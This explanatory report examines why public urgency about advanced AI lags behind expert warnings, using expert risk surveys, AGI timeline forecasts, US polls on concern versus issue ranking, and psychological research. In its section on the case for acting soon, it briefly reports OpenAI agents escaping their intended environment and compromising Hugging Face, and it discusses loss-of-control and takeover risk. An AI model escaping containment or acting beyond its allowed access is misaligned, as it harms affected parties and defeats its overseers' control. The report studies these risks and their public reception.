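# Why public urgency about advanced AI lags behind expert warnings, and what leads business leaders and policymakers to engage

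## What do the experts who sound urgent believe, and do experts agree?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise requires human intelligence, such as writing, programming or diagnosing a disease. Many of the people who build the most advanced systems warn that AI could do enormous harm and that governments and companies have little time left to prepare. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI worries them too, but few name it as the country's main problem. This could be a failure of public understanding or a sensible ordering of problems. The answer is open to dispute and depends partly on what the experts believe.

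### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled human. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. AI risk is the chance that AI causes serious harm, ranging from job losses and misuse to loss of human control. Catastrophic risk is the part of AI risk that involves mass death, loss of human control or human extinction. A parent who worries about faked videos or a daughter's job prospects is worried about AI risk, but may never have thought about catastrophic risk.

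Another four words describe how people respond to a danger. Suppose a town has an old road bridge. A resident who tells a pollster that the bridge is worrying has expressed concern. Salience is how high the resident ranks the bridge against rents, schools and crime. Urgency is the belief that repairs must start soon and that delay will do harm. Engagement is something a leader visibly does, such as a council vote to pay for the repairs. One of these can be present for a long time without the others. For example, residents may worry about the bridge for twenty years but still vote on rents at every election.

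### The argument for acting soon

Experts who want quick action usually make four claims: AI capabilities are growing fast, methods for controlling AI systems are imperfect, some possible harms are irreversible, and institutions need years to respond. The urgency comes from the combination, because fast progress would be much less frightening with reliable controls, and people could learn from early accidents if every accident were recoverable.

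Speed is the easiest of these to measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3.1 hours. The institute's experts had given a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of the year.

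Experts can now point to incidents as evidence that controls are weak. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then paused parts of its work on frontier models, the most advanced kind. The episode is good evidence that containment can fail, but weaker evidence that people would be unable to regain control, since OpenAI was still able to pause the work.

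The remaining claim is irreversibility. Much of the argument depends on it, and it has the least direct evidence. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, and argues that the decisive evidence may arrive too late to use. Nobody can observe a permanent loss of control beforehand, so people have to judge this claim on theory and on analogy with smaller failures.

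Foreign policy specialists give some support to the claim that institutions are slow. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, only 5% of respondents expected domestic bodies such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI, and more than 70% thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. Waiting for an accident is tolerable if a country can recover from it. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that published a widely read disaster scenario in 2025, does not want to take that chance. It proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

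### Which experts?

AI experts fall into several groups with different knowledge and interests. Researchers at AI companies see unreleased systems firsthand, but their pay depends on the industry. University researchers are less tied to the industry but often work on narrow applications. Most AI safety specialists chose their field because they already thought the danger was large.

The best-known comparison of expert and public views is *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center study. It surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts, people who speak and publish at AI conferences, between August and October of that year. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Asked about the growing use of AI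 in daily life, 51% of the public and 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited.

On this measure the public was more pessimistic than the experts, contrary to the usual picture of alarmed experts and a relaxed population. The two groups were closer on other questions. About 70% of experts and 66% of adults were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and majorities of both worried more about too little regulation than too much. Experts also differed by employer. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private firms. Pew had no census of AI experts to weight its sample against, so the expert figures describe only those who replied.

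Someone can be optimistic about AI overall, expecting it to cure diseases and raise incomes, and still think there is a one-in-ten chance that it ends very badly. Many scientists seem to hold both views. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, cite a survey by Bao and colleagues of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

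### From the 2023 statement to the present

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). In a YouGov poll two months later, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the same sentence. But it included no deadline or specific measure, so a person could endorse it without feeling any urgency in the sense used here.

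Later appeals have been more specific. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called for an international framework that could be used to slow frontier development (Hsiao, 2026, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*). By September, the heads of rival companies were also asking for restraint, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* attributes to a series of incidents and warnings.

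Signatures show that many experts are alarmed, but not what share. People long relied on a 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues to estimate that share. Grace and colleagues asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, Kestin and Soares note. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

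Critics objected to the question itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized its framing, which brings up extinction with people who might not have raised it themselves. O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking for probabilities treats researchers as prophets and hides their uncertainty. Their survey of 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 included an open question about respondents' biggest worry. Only 3% named existential risk, meaning the end of humanity or a comparable permanent loss. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%). In the same survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

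This finding qualifies the earlier figures but does not refute them. The invitation went to almost 100,000 authors, and fewer than one in twelve completed the survey. More important, asking people for the *one* thing that worries them most measures something close to salience. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance could consistently answer "misinformation". Researchers can acknowledge a catastrophic risk when asked about it and still put other worries first, much as the public does. Their answers also date from mid-2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey, from November 2026, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

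### Probabilities and dates in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel every month. The panel includes computer scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers. The institute also asks the same questions of members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction.

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists estimated in May and June the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert estimate was 2% if progress stays slow and AI is merely a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Optimists and pessimists agreed that the risk rises because faster progress leaves policy and society less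 time to adapt. The dispute about recoverable harm recurred here, with some panellists expecting smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before deaths reached that level.

Individual estimates of the probability of "doom" vary widely around the medians. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a range from effectively zero to 99.9%, the estimate of the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean a permanent loss of power.

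Safety specialists give much higher estimates. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in 2026. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The middle half of answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range from 5% to 95%. The organisers acknowledge that people who attend such a summit are more likely to be concerned already, and one commenter guessed that the invitees represented perhaps 30% of thinking in the field. Even so, the respondents leaned slightly against putting more resources into the risk of AI seizing power by itself, while wanting much more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power.

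Experts disagree partly about values, and surveys of probabilities can't settle that. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high". Another reader might find the panel's 10% reassuring. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* addressed values more directly by surveying 111 national security experts. According to the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% of them put the chance of an AI catastrophe at or above the level at which they would stop pushing to keep the American lead.

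Experts also disagree about dates. The table gives the year by which each group thought there was a 50% chance of very capable AI. It begins with an early poll from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016).

| Who answered | What would have to exist | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in the poll by Müller and Bostrom | "High-level machine intelligence" | 2040–2050 |
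| AI authors, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2047 |
| The same authors, 2023 | Machines able to take over every occupation | 2116 |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Machines able to do over 90% of 2025 jobs better and more cheaply | 2033 |
| Forecasting panel, April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at up to five times the cost | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

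Readers should treat such dates with care, because the same researchers' answers in 2023 shifted by 69 years when the question changed from tasks to occupations. The forecasting panel gave an 80% chance that most of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert saw a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. An institution that needs ten years to prepare is already late if we expect AGI in 2033, and it has some time to spare if we expect AGI in 2050, though not much given the 25% chance by 2039.

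The forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* were mostly right about that year's benchmarks for AI research skills. Half of them also expected human-level AI by 2030, and three-quarters gave a better than 10% chance that it would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes. Their accuracy about benchmarks supports the claim that capabilities are growing fast, but it doesn't test their estimates of catastrophic risk.

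Experts on the 2026 panel were again more hopeful than the public about AI's effect over the next 20 years, but they also thought a large AI disaster was more likely. Among experts, 57.5% expected a positive effect, compared with 42% of the public. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, they connected rapid progress with longer lives and greater wealth. Yet the median expert saw a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, while the median member of the public saw a 35% chance.

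Still, the public is already concerned about AI, even though experts are not unanimous. In October 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), and eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). This raises the question of why such widespread concern does not become a priority.

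## How worried is the public, and how high does AI rank?

Polls from 2026 measure the gap between how worried people are about AI and how high they rank it among other issues. Much of the apparent contradiction comes from how the questions are designed.

### Concern

In a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 38% were very concerned, 35% were somewhat concerned, and 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The poll surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

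It was easy to answer "yes" because respondents only had to worry about something AI could *potentially* do. Someone who shared the median view of the forecasting panel in the previous section, and put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century between 2% and 10%, could truthfully answer "somewhat concerned", and so could someone who had never thought about the matter before the survey call. The 38% who chose "very concerned" are probably a better guide to how many people feel strongly.

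The timing may have raised the figure a little, since the interviews followed widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents. But the same survey showed no sudden panic about AI in general. The share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives was 53%, almost unchanged since March.

People imagine different things going wrong with AI, and the 73% figure doesn't distinguish between them. When Quinnipiac University Poll asked which worried them more, 52% of respondents chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Many of the experts who sound most urgent are thinking about loss of control, while much of the public seems to be thinking about criminals, hostile governments or reckless companies.

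Two polls about eight months apart found nearly the same share of Americans saying that AI is developing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), based on a survey from 17 to 23 February, found that 63% thought so, while 19% thought the pace about right, 2% thought it too slow and 16% were not sure. In a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, 64% said too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow, as Fortune reported on 8 October. People who are unsure may choose "about right" or "too slow" when a poll doesn't offer "not sure" as an answer, which would leave the "too fast" share unchanged.

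YouGov got a somewhat higher figure, 71%, from a similar question in early May. Its next poll on the subject, from 29 May to 1 June, found that majorities of Democrats (71%), Republicans (66%) and independents (59%) said AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026). The partisan gap was wider in AP-NORC's autumn poll, where about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans chose "too fast". Opinion may have shifted over the summer, as President Trump argued against slowing down, or the difference may just be between the two pollsters. The age patterns also differ. YouGov found adults under 45 a bit more comfortable with the pace than older adults, but AP-NORC found people under 30 more worried than people over 60. I trust the national totals here more than the subgroup results.

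### Support for rules

Large majorities also want the government to act on AI. In the September survey, 74% of adults said it was very important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and another 17% said it was somewhat important. When asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development, 86% were in favour and 9% were against. Quinnipiac University Poll then gave people four options for what US companies should do about the pace of development, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down.

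The 86% is more informative than most such figures because the question mentions a downside. But that downside falls on AI companies, which most Americans distrust, and supporting the standards doesn't require anyone to give up a tax cut or a hospital. A person can want safety standards without minding much whether Congress acts on them this year or in five years. The 30% who chose to stop come closest to urgency as defined earlier, since they want action before the next powerful system exists.

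People want protection from ordinary harms about as much as from extraordinary ones. In AP-NORC's autumn poll, about 8 in 10 adults wanted the government to protect the workforce, and about as many wanted it to keep AI under human control. Only about half put the same importance on promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer on competing with China, Fortune reports. Voters also support some narrower rules. In a June poll, 68% supported a law that would limit AI use to people over 16, according to Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026).

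### Ranking

Salience is harder to measure, and pollsters have tried several methods. AP-NORC used the one most favorable to AI in its survey of 8 to 12 October, just before the midterm elections. It let people count several issues among the most important for their vote. Of 1,119 adults, 85% included the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the war with Iran and 35% AI, EconoTimes reports.

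The figures may describe only registered voters, because EconoTimes' *Poll Finds Economy and Cost of Living Tie as Top Midterm Issues* (2026) puts the Iran war at 62% among all adults, and Associated Press' *Frustrated with Trump, voters overwhelmingly want change in Washington* (2026) gives the poll's main results for registered voters. The difference matters little here, given the margin of error of 3.9 points. Either way, about a third of the public treats AI as a serious voting issue, a large share for a subject that barely figured in politics a few years ago.

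Other polls that month found similar issues at the top. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war led voters' priorities in Gallup's October survey. Sanders and Catalini (2026), in *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*, report that about 8 in 10 registered voters wanted the next Congress to make lowering the cost of living one of its highest priorities, and about 7 in 10 said the same of ending the war. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reports that inflation had been the top issue for four years and that the share of Americans naming it had just reached a new high.

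AI ranks far lower when people have to choose between issues. From 11 to 14 June, Echelon Insights showed 1,012 likely voters a list of 16 issues in random order and asked for "the biggest issue facing the country today". Cost of living came first with 29%, followed by political corruption with 14%. AI got 1%. Another 3% chose AI as the second biggest issue, so 4% of voters put it in their top two. Education, taxes, gun rights and climate change also got 1% as first choices, so a low share doesn't mean that voters don't care about an issue.

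Gallup asks people, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?", without giving them a list of answers. For the July round, it interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone between the 1st and the 19th (Gallup, 2026). The category closest to AI is "Advancement of computers/technology". Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows that this category never received more than 1% of responses between March and September. In September, 30% named the government and poor leadership.

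Pew found much the same when it asked an open-ended question, from 6 to 12 July, about which one issue people would most like to hear their local candidates for Congress discuss. Among the 2,779 registered voters, 29% named an economic issue, 9% government ethics and reform, 7% immigration and 5% health care. AI fell short of the 4% needed to appear in the published list (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*).

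### How one public can give 73%, 35% and 1%

The same person can give very different answers about AI without changing her mind or contradicting herself, because the polls ask different questions. A nurse who has seen the news about runaway agents might tell a pollster in September that she is "somewhat" concerned that AI could threaten human survival, which puts her in the 73%. In October she might pick AI as one of the most important issues for her vote, along with the economy, the cost of living and health care, which puts her in the 35%. If she is then asked for the single biggest issue facing the country, she might name the cost of living, and her answer would add nothing to AI's share.

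When a pollster asks about a single worry, respondents don't have to think of the danger themselves or weigh it against others, so a majority will normally say they are concerned. Earlier in 2026, Gallup asked people to rate 16 national issues separately, and at least a slight majority worried about each one (Gallup, 2026). On average, 43% worried "a great deal" about an issue. Quinnipiac's wording differs, so the comparison is rough, but 38% "very concerned" about human survival would look fairly ordinary on that list.

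Asking people to rate each issue's importance to their vote is a stricter test, because it makes them think about the election, but they can still say yes to as many issues as they like. AP-NORC's five percentages add up to 337%, so the average respondent counted more than three of the five issues among the most important. The economy and the cost of living overlap, and someone upset about grocery prices could pick both. The 35% for AI therefore doesn't mean that AI has 35% of the public's attention, or even that it is a top-three issue for 35% of voters.

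Asking voters to choose a single issue is an even stricter test, because it doesn't count second choices. If every voter thought AI was the second most important issue, AI would score 0%. Echelon's follow-up question helps rule out a large group of voters who rank AI second, since it found only 3%.

Open questions also rely on memory, because people have to think of an issue without prompting, and they tend to mention what they have just paid for, argued about or seen on television. Pollsters then have to sort the answers, and someone who tells Gallup that robots are taking all the jobs might be counted under "Unemployment/Jobs", which also drew just 1% in September. But Gallup accepts more than one answer from each person (the September answers add up to 133%), which should make a minor issue slightly more likely to appear.

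Other issues appeared in the same formats, so comparing them with AI can help show how much of the fall from 35% to 1% is due to the format alone.

| Poll and task | AI | Health care | Cost of living | Iran or Middle East war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, October, in EconoTimes: say which issues are among the most important for your vote | 35% | 69% | 84% | 64% |
| Echelon Insights, June: choose the single biggest issue from a list | 1% | 4% | 29% | No such option |
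| Gallup, September: name the most important problem in your own words | 1% (all technology) | 3% | 13% | 7% |

Health care falls from 69% to 4%, yet the public clearly cares about medical bills. In April, 73% of adults called the affordability of health care a "very big problem" for the country (Gracia and Shepard, 2026, *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems*). Most of the drop for AI is therefore what we should expect from any issue that isn't the leading one.

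The question format explains most of AI's drop when people have to choose one issue, but perhaps not all of it. Health care kept about one supporter in 17 and the cost of living about one in three, while AI kept about one in 35. These ratios are crude, since a published 1% could be anything from 0.5% to just under 1.5%, and the samples differ. But they are consistent with AI being the third, fifth or eighth issue for many people and the first for hardly anyone. AI also ranks behind health care, the cost of living and the war on every measure in the table that includes them, so the format affects the size of the gap but doesn't close it.

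The dates differ too. Echelon's 1% comes from June, before the summer's appeals from AI company staff and before rival company heads called for restraint, while the 73% and the 35% come from the autumn. Gallup's monthly series is the best check on whether AI rose in between. Its technology category went from less than half a percent in June and July to 1% in August and September, which may be a small rise or only rounding. AI could still have jumped in October, after those interviews, but it would have been competing with inflation, which set a record as the top issue that month.

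Polls can also miss concern about AI by not asking about it. In Gracia and Shepard's survey, 5,103 adults rated 13 national problems, including drug addiction, domestic terrorism and the inability of the parties to work together, but not AI. We can't tell from it whether people would have rated AI above unemployment (which 36% called a "very big problem") or illegal immigration (38%), two issues that politicians often talk about. Pollsters choose their lists partly from what already seems politically important, so a rising issue may go unmeasured for a while.

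### Since 2023

Americans' concern about AI seems to have dipped and recovered over the past three years, rather than grown steadily. In the longest comparable series, which Gallup runs with Bentley University, the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026 (Gallup, *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026).

The recovery hides a larger change among adults under 30. The share who thought AI did more harm than good was 30% in 2023 and 27% in 2024, but 47% in 2026. They are now the most sceptical age group, although they grew up with the technology and use it heavily. The share of people who call themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI also rose, from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026. These are self-ratings, and the survey can't show that learning about AI makes people dislike it. Still, the pattern fits poorly with the view that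 the public worries about AI only because it doesn't understand it.

Levels of concern also depend on wording here. In the same year, 39% told Gallup that AI does more harm than good, compared with 53% in Quinnipiac's poll, probably mainly because Gallup offered a middle option. In Gallup's poll, 52% said AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and only 9% said it does more good. Quinnipiac reported only two sides, and 34% chose "more good than harm". When Echelon Insights asked whether AI would be more helpful or harmful for humanity, 43% chose harmful and 36% helpful. The three questions also concern different things (society, daily life and humanity), so it is better to compare a poll with its own earlier results than with another pollster's.

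Worry about jobs has risen more clearly. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey from March, similarly found that 7 in 10 respondents expected AI to cut jobs, with the youngest adults the most pessimistic.

No consistent poll series tracks public fear of extinction from AI. In 2023, 70% of voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, and in 2026, 73% told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival, but the two polls used different questions. A large majority already endorsed the worry in 2023, which left less room for the great progress in AI since then to raise that number.

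### Other countries

The American public is among the more worried about AI. In early 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited (*How People Around the World View AI*, 2025). About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% in South Korea. The median across the 25 countries was 34%.

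This variation in concern is hard to explain by exposure to technology alone, since computers are widespread in South Korea. It also makes American polls a poor guide to public opinion elsewhere. South Korean and Italian politicians, for example, face electorates with quite different views on AI. But Pew asked only about AI in daily life, not about catastrophic risk.

The problems that people rank above AI also differ by country. Between March and October 2025, Gallup asked roughly 1,000 people in each of 107 countries to name their country's most important problem, and the economy was the most common answer worldwide. The United States was one of only nine countries to put politics first, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026), and only Taiwan, under pressure from China, had a significantly higher share of people naming politics.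 In the United States, AI therefore competes for public attention with anger at the government as well as with concern about prices.

### Voters who expect extinction but rank other issues higher

The comparisons so far used different groups of people, but the gap between how much Americans worry about AI and how high they rank it as a priority also appears when the same people answer both questions. Differences between the groups therefore can't explain it.

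The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, while 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that a quarter of all voters surveyed thought extinction likely but did not list AI as a top-two issue. Thinking extinction likely is a much stronger view than being concerned that it could happen.

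Voters who expect AI to end humanity seem hardly any more likely than other voters to treat it as a leading issue. If 27% think extinction is likely, and 25% think so without ranking AI in their top two issues, then about 2% do both, or roughly 7% of those who expect extinction. Among everyone else, between 5% and 6% put AI in their top two. The published numbers are too rounded to support a firm conclusion.

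In Echelon's June survey, 43% of voters thought AI would be harmful for humanity on balance, but only 4% ranked it first or second among issues. At least 39% must therefore have expected harm and ranked two other issues higher.

The headline's "don't care" goes too far because it groups a voter who ranks AI third, behind the cost of living and corruption, with one who never thinks about it. The October AP-NORC result suggests that there may be many voters like the first. Some respondents may also say "likely" loosely to express gloom about technology, as people say a politician will destroy the country without fully meaning it. And a voter could sincerely expect extinction but doubt that a member of Congress would do anything about it.

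Another explanation, from Jain and a colleague, is that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. Gallup's numbers on work fit this fairly well. While 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, only 27% of workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, according to Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*. The second figure rose seven points in a year.

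## Why can a danger people acknowledge fail to feel urgent?

Psychologists have many explanations for why people neglect dangers they know about. Some, such as denial, explain why people are unconcerned, so they fit poorly in a country where most adults say they are concerned about AI. Others explain why a worried person might still put other problems, such as rent, first, and these fit the polls better. But most of the evidence comes from research on climate change, pandemics or charitable giving, and often applies to AI only by analogy.

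### Avoiding thoughts of death

PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, thinks most people first respond to the idea of extinction from AI with ridicule, denial and disbelief. Its *The difficult psychology of existential risk* suggests that one reason is that people don't like to think about their own death.

The idea goes back to the anthropologist Ernest Becker's book *The Denial of Death* (1973). In the 1980s the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed it into terror management theory. According to the theory, reminders of death make people anxious, so they push the thought away and then defend the beliefs and groups that make their lives feel meaningful.

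*Evidence for Terror Management Theory* (Rosenblatt, Greenberg and colleagues, 1989) describes an early test in which 22 municipal judges set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Judges who had just answered questions about their own death set it at $455 on average, while the others set it at $50. Burke, Martens and Faucher (2010) reviewed 277 of the experiments that followed and found a fairly large average effect. But journals publish experiments that find an effect more readily than those that don't, so an average of published experiments can be much too high.

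A larger test, *Many Labs 4* (Klein et al., 2022), repeated a 1994 experiment in 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants. In the original, American students who had written about their own death showed a stronger preference for the writer of a pro-American essay over the writer of an anti-American one. *Many Labs 4* found no such effect, with or without advice from the original researchers. Pyszczynski and others objected that some laboratories had recruited fewer people than planned, and that the effect reappeared when they excluded those laboratories and looked only at the versions that followed expert advice. The theory still has defenders, but it is a weak basis for conclusions about AI.

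If thoughts of death led people to deny the danger, we would also expect few to tell pollsters they were worried, but many do. A milder version of the explanation is that people admit the worry and then avoid dwelling on it, which PauseAI calls compartmentalization. This could explain why hardly anyone mentions AI in response to an open question. However, we would then expect people to avoid dwelling on war too, since it also involves death, and the war with Iran ranked high among voters' issues.

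Hearing about extinction at length also doesn't seem to make everyone recoil. Kestin and Soares report that during a public talk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, although these people had chosen to attend.

### Psychological distance

Campaigners are often advised to make a danger feel close. This advice draws on construal level theory, in which the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope proposed that people think more abstractly about things that are far away in time or space, happen to people unlike themselves, or seem improbable. For example, a wedding guest thinks about celebrating the couple's love a year beforehand, but about what to wear and how to get there the day before. The theory suggests that "loss of human control" over AI stays an abstract idea, while a rent increase has a date and an amount.

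In 1998 Liberman and Trope asked people to imagine doing everyday things either tomorrow or next year. Participants then chose between two descriptions of each action, one about how to do it and one about its purpose. "Locking a door", for instance, could be described as "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". People who imagined next year chose the purpose more often. The difference was 0.92 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment.

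*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment and a 2006 study of distance in space in many laboratories, and added two new tests of the remaining kinds of distance. The four tests had a total of 11,775 participants from 27 countries and regions.

| Kind of distance | Original effect | Effect in the new study |
|---|---|---|
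| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Likelihood | No original study | 0.03 |
| Other people | No original study | −0.27 |

Positive numbers support the theory. The negative result for other people disappeared once Calderon and colleagues controlled for how pleasant the answers sounded. That leaves one effect barely distinguishable from zero and three that are absent.

A published reply, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, blames the way the replication was carried out, including inattentive participants, people who were not native speakers of the study's language, poor translations and confusing instructions. It also presents a reanalysis and a new experiment that both show an effect of time. Some of these complaints may be fair, but they would have to explain why the replication found less than a tenth of the original effect. The replication is also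 consistent with an earlier reanalysis of published studies, in which Maier and colleagues estimated the effect to be near zero after correcting for publication bias.

The replication tested only whether distance makes thinking more abstract. Campaigners care about whether distance affects motivation, and the best evidence on that comes from climate change. Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) reviewed the literature in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* and concluded that most people already see climate change as happening now and close by, and that making it feel closer does not reliably lead to more action. In the two surveys in *Climate Change From a Distance*, respondents most often disagreed with statements that climate change was distant. Other studies do link closeness with engagement, and *Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety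 to promote climate engagement* calls the evidence mixed.

Newer experiments suggest that making a risk feel closer can change attitudes on some issues. In two experiments reported in *The As-If Machine* (2026), participants worked with an AI system to write a personal story about what would happen if a long-term risk came true. One experiment was about cuts to science funding and the other was about the cybersecurity of satellites. Writing the story made both risks feel closer than reading an expert's story did, by nearly the same amount (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations). But attitudes to policy shifted by only 0.16 standard deviations for science funding, compared with 0.54 for satellites. Something other than closeness must explain the difference, perhaps that few participants already had an opinion about satellite security.

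None of these studies was about AI risk. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Humanity isn’t remotely longtermist*, is closer to the subject but has no data. It argues that many people who dismiss the danger from AGI turn out, after some conversation, to believe that AGI won't arrive in their lifetimes. That may be true of some sceptics, but about two-thirds of Americans already say AI is advancing too fast, so they are unlikely to see it as a problem only for later generations.

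A more promising explanation is that people expect the harm to fall on someone else. Far more Americans expect AI to cut jobs than worry about losing their own. But they may be right. If AI eliminated one job in five, four out of five workers could correctly predict that many jobs would be lost and that they would keep theirs.

### Exponential growth

People may also accept that AI is dangerous but misjudge how much time is left. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each period, such as doubling every six months. Someone who sees it grow from 1 to 2 and assumes growth in a straight line will expect it to reach 3 after another six months, when it will reach 4.

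| Months from now | Actual value | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 4 | 3 |
| 18 | 8 | 4 |
| 24 | 16 | 5 |

After one year, the forecaster is off by only a quarter and has little reason to change methods. After two years, the forecast is 5 and the true value is 16. After four years, the forecast is 9 and the true value is 256.

In the classic experiment, Wagenaar and Sagaria (*Misperception of Exponential Growth*, 1975) showed people a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to predict its value five years later. At the same rate of growth it would be about 22,000, but about two-thirds of participants gave an answer less than a tenth of that. Later researchers found similar mistakes with compound interest and infections.

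The mistake can also affect support for policy. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast found that Americans tended to think of the growth in coronavirus cases as a straight line. Participants taught to avoid the error expected faster growth and were more supportive of social distancing (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*). This explanation perhaps has the most reliable experimental evidence of all those discussed here.

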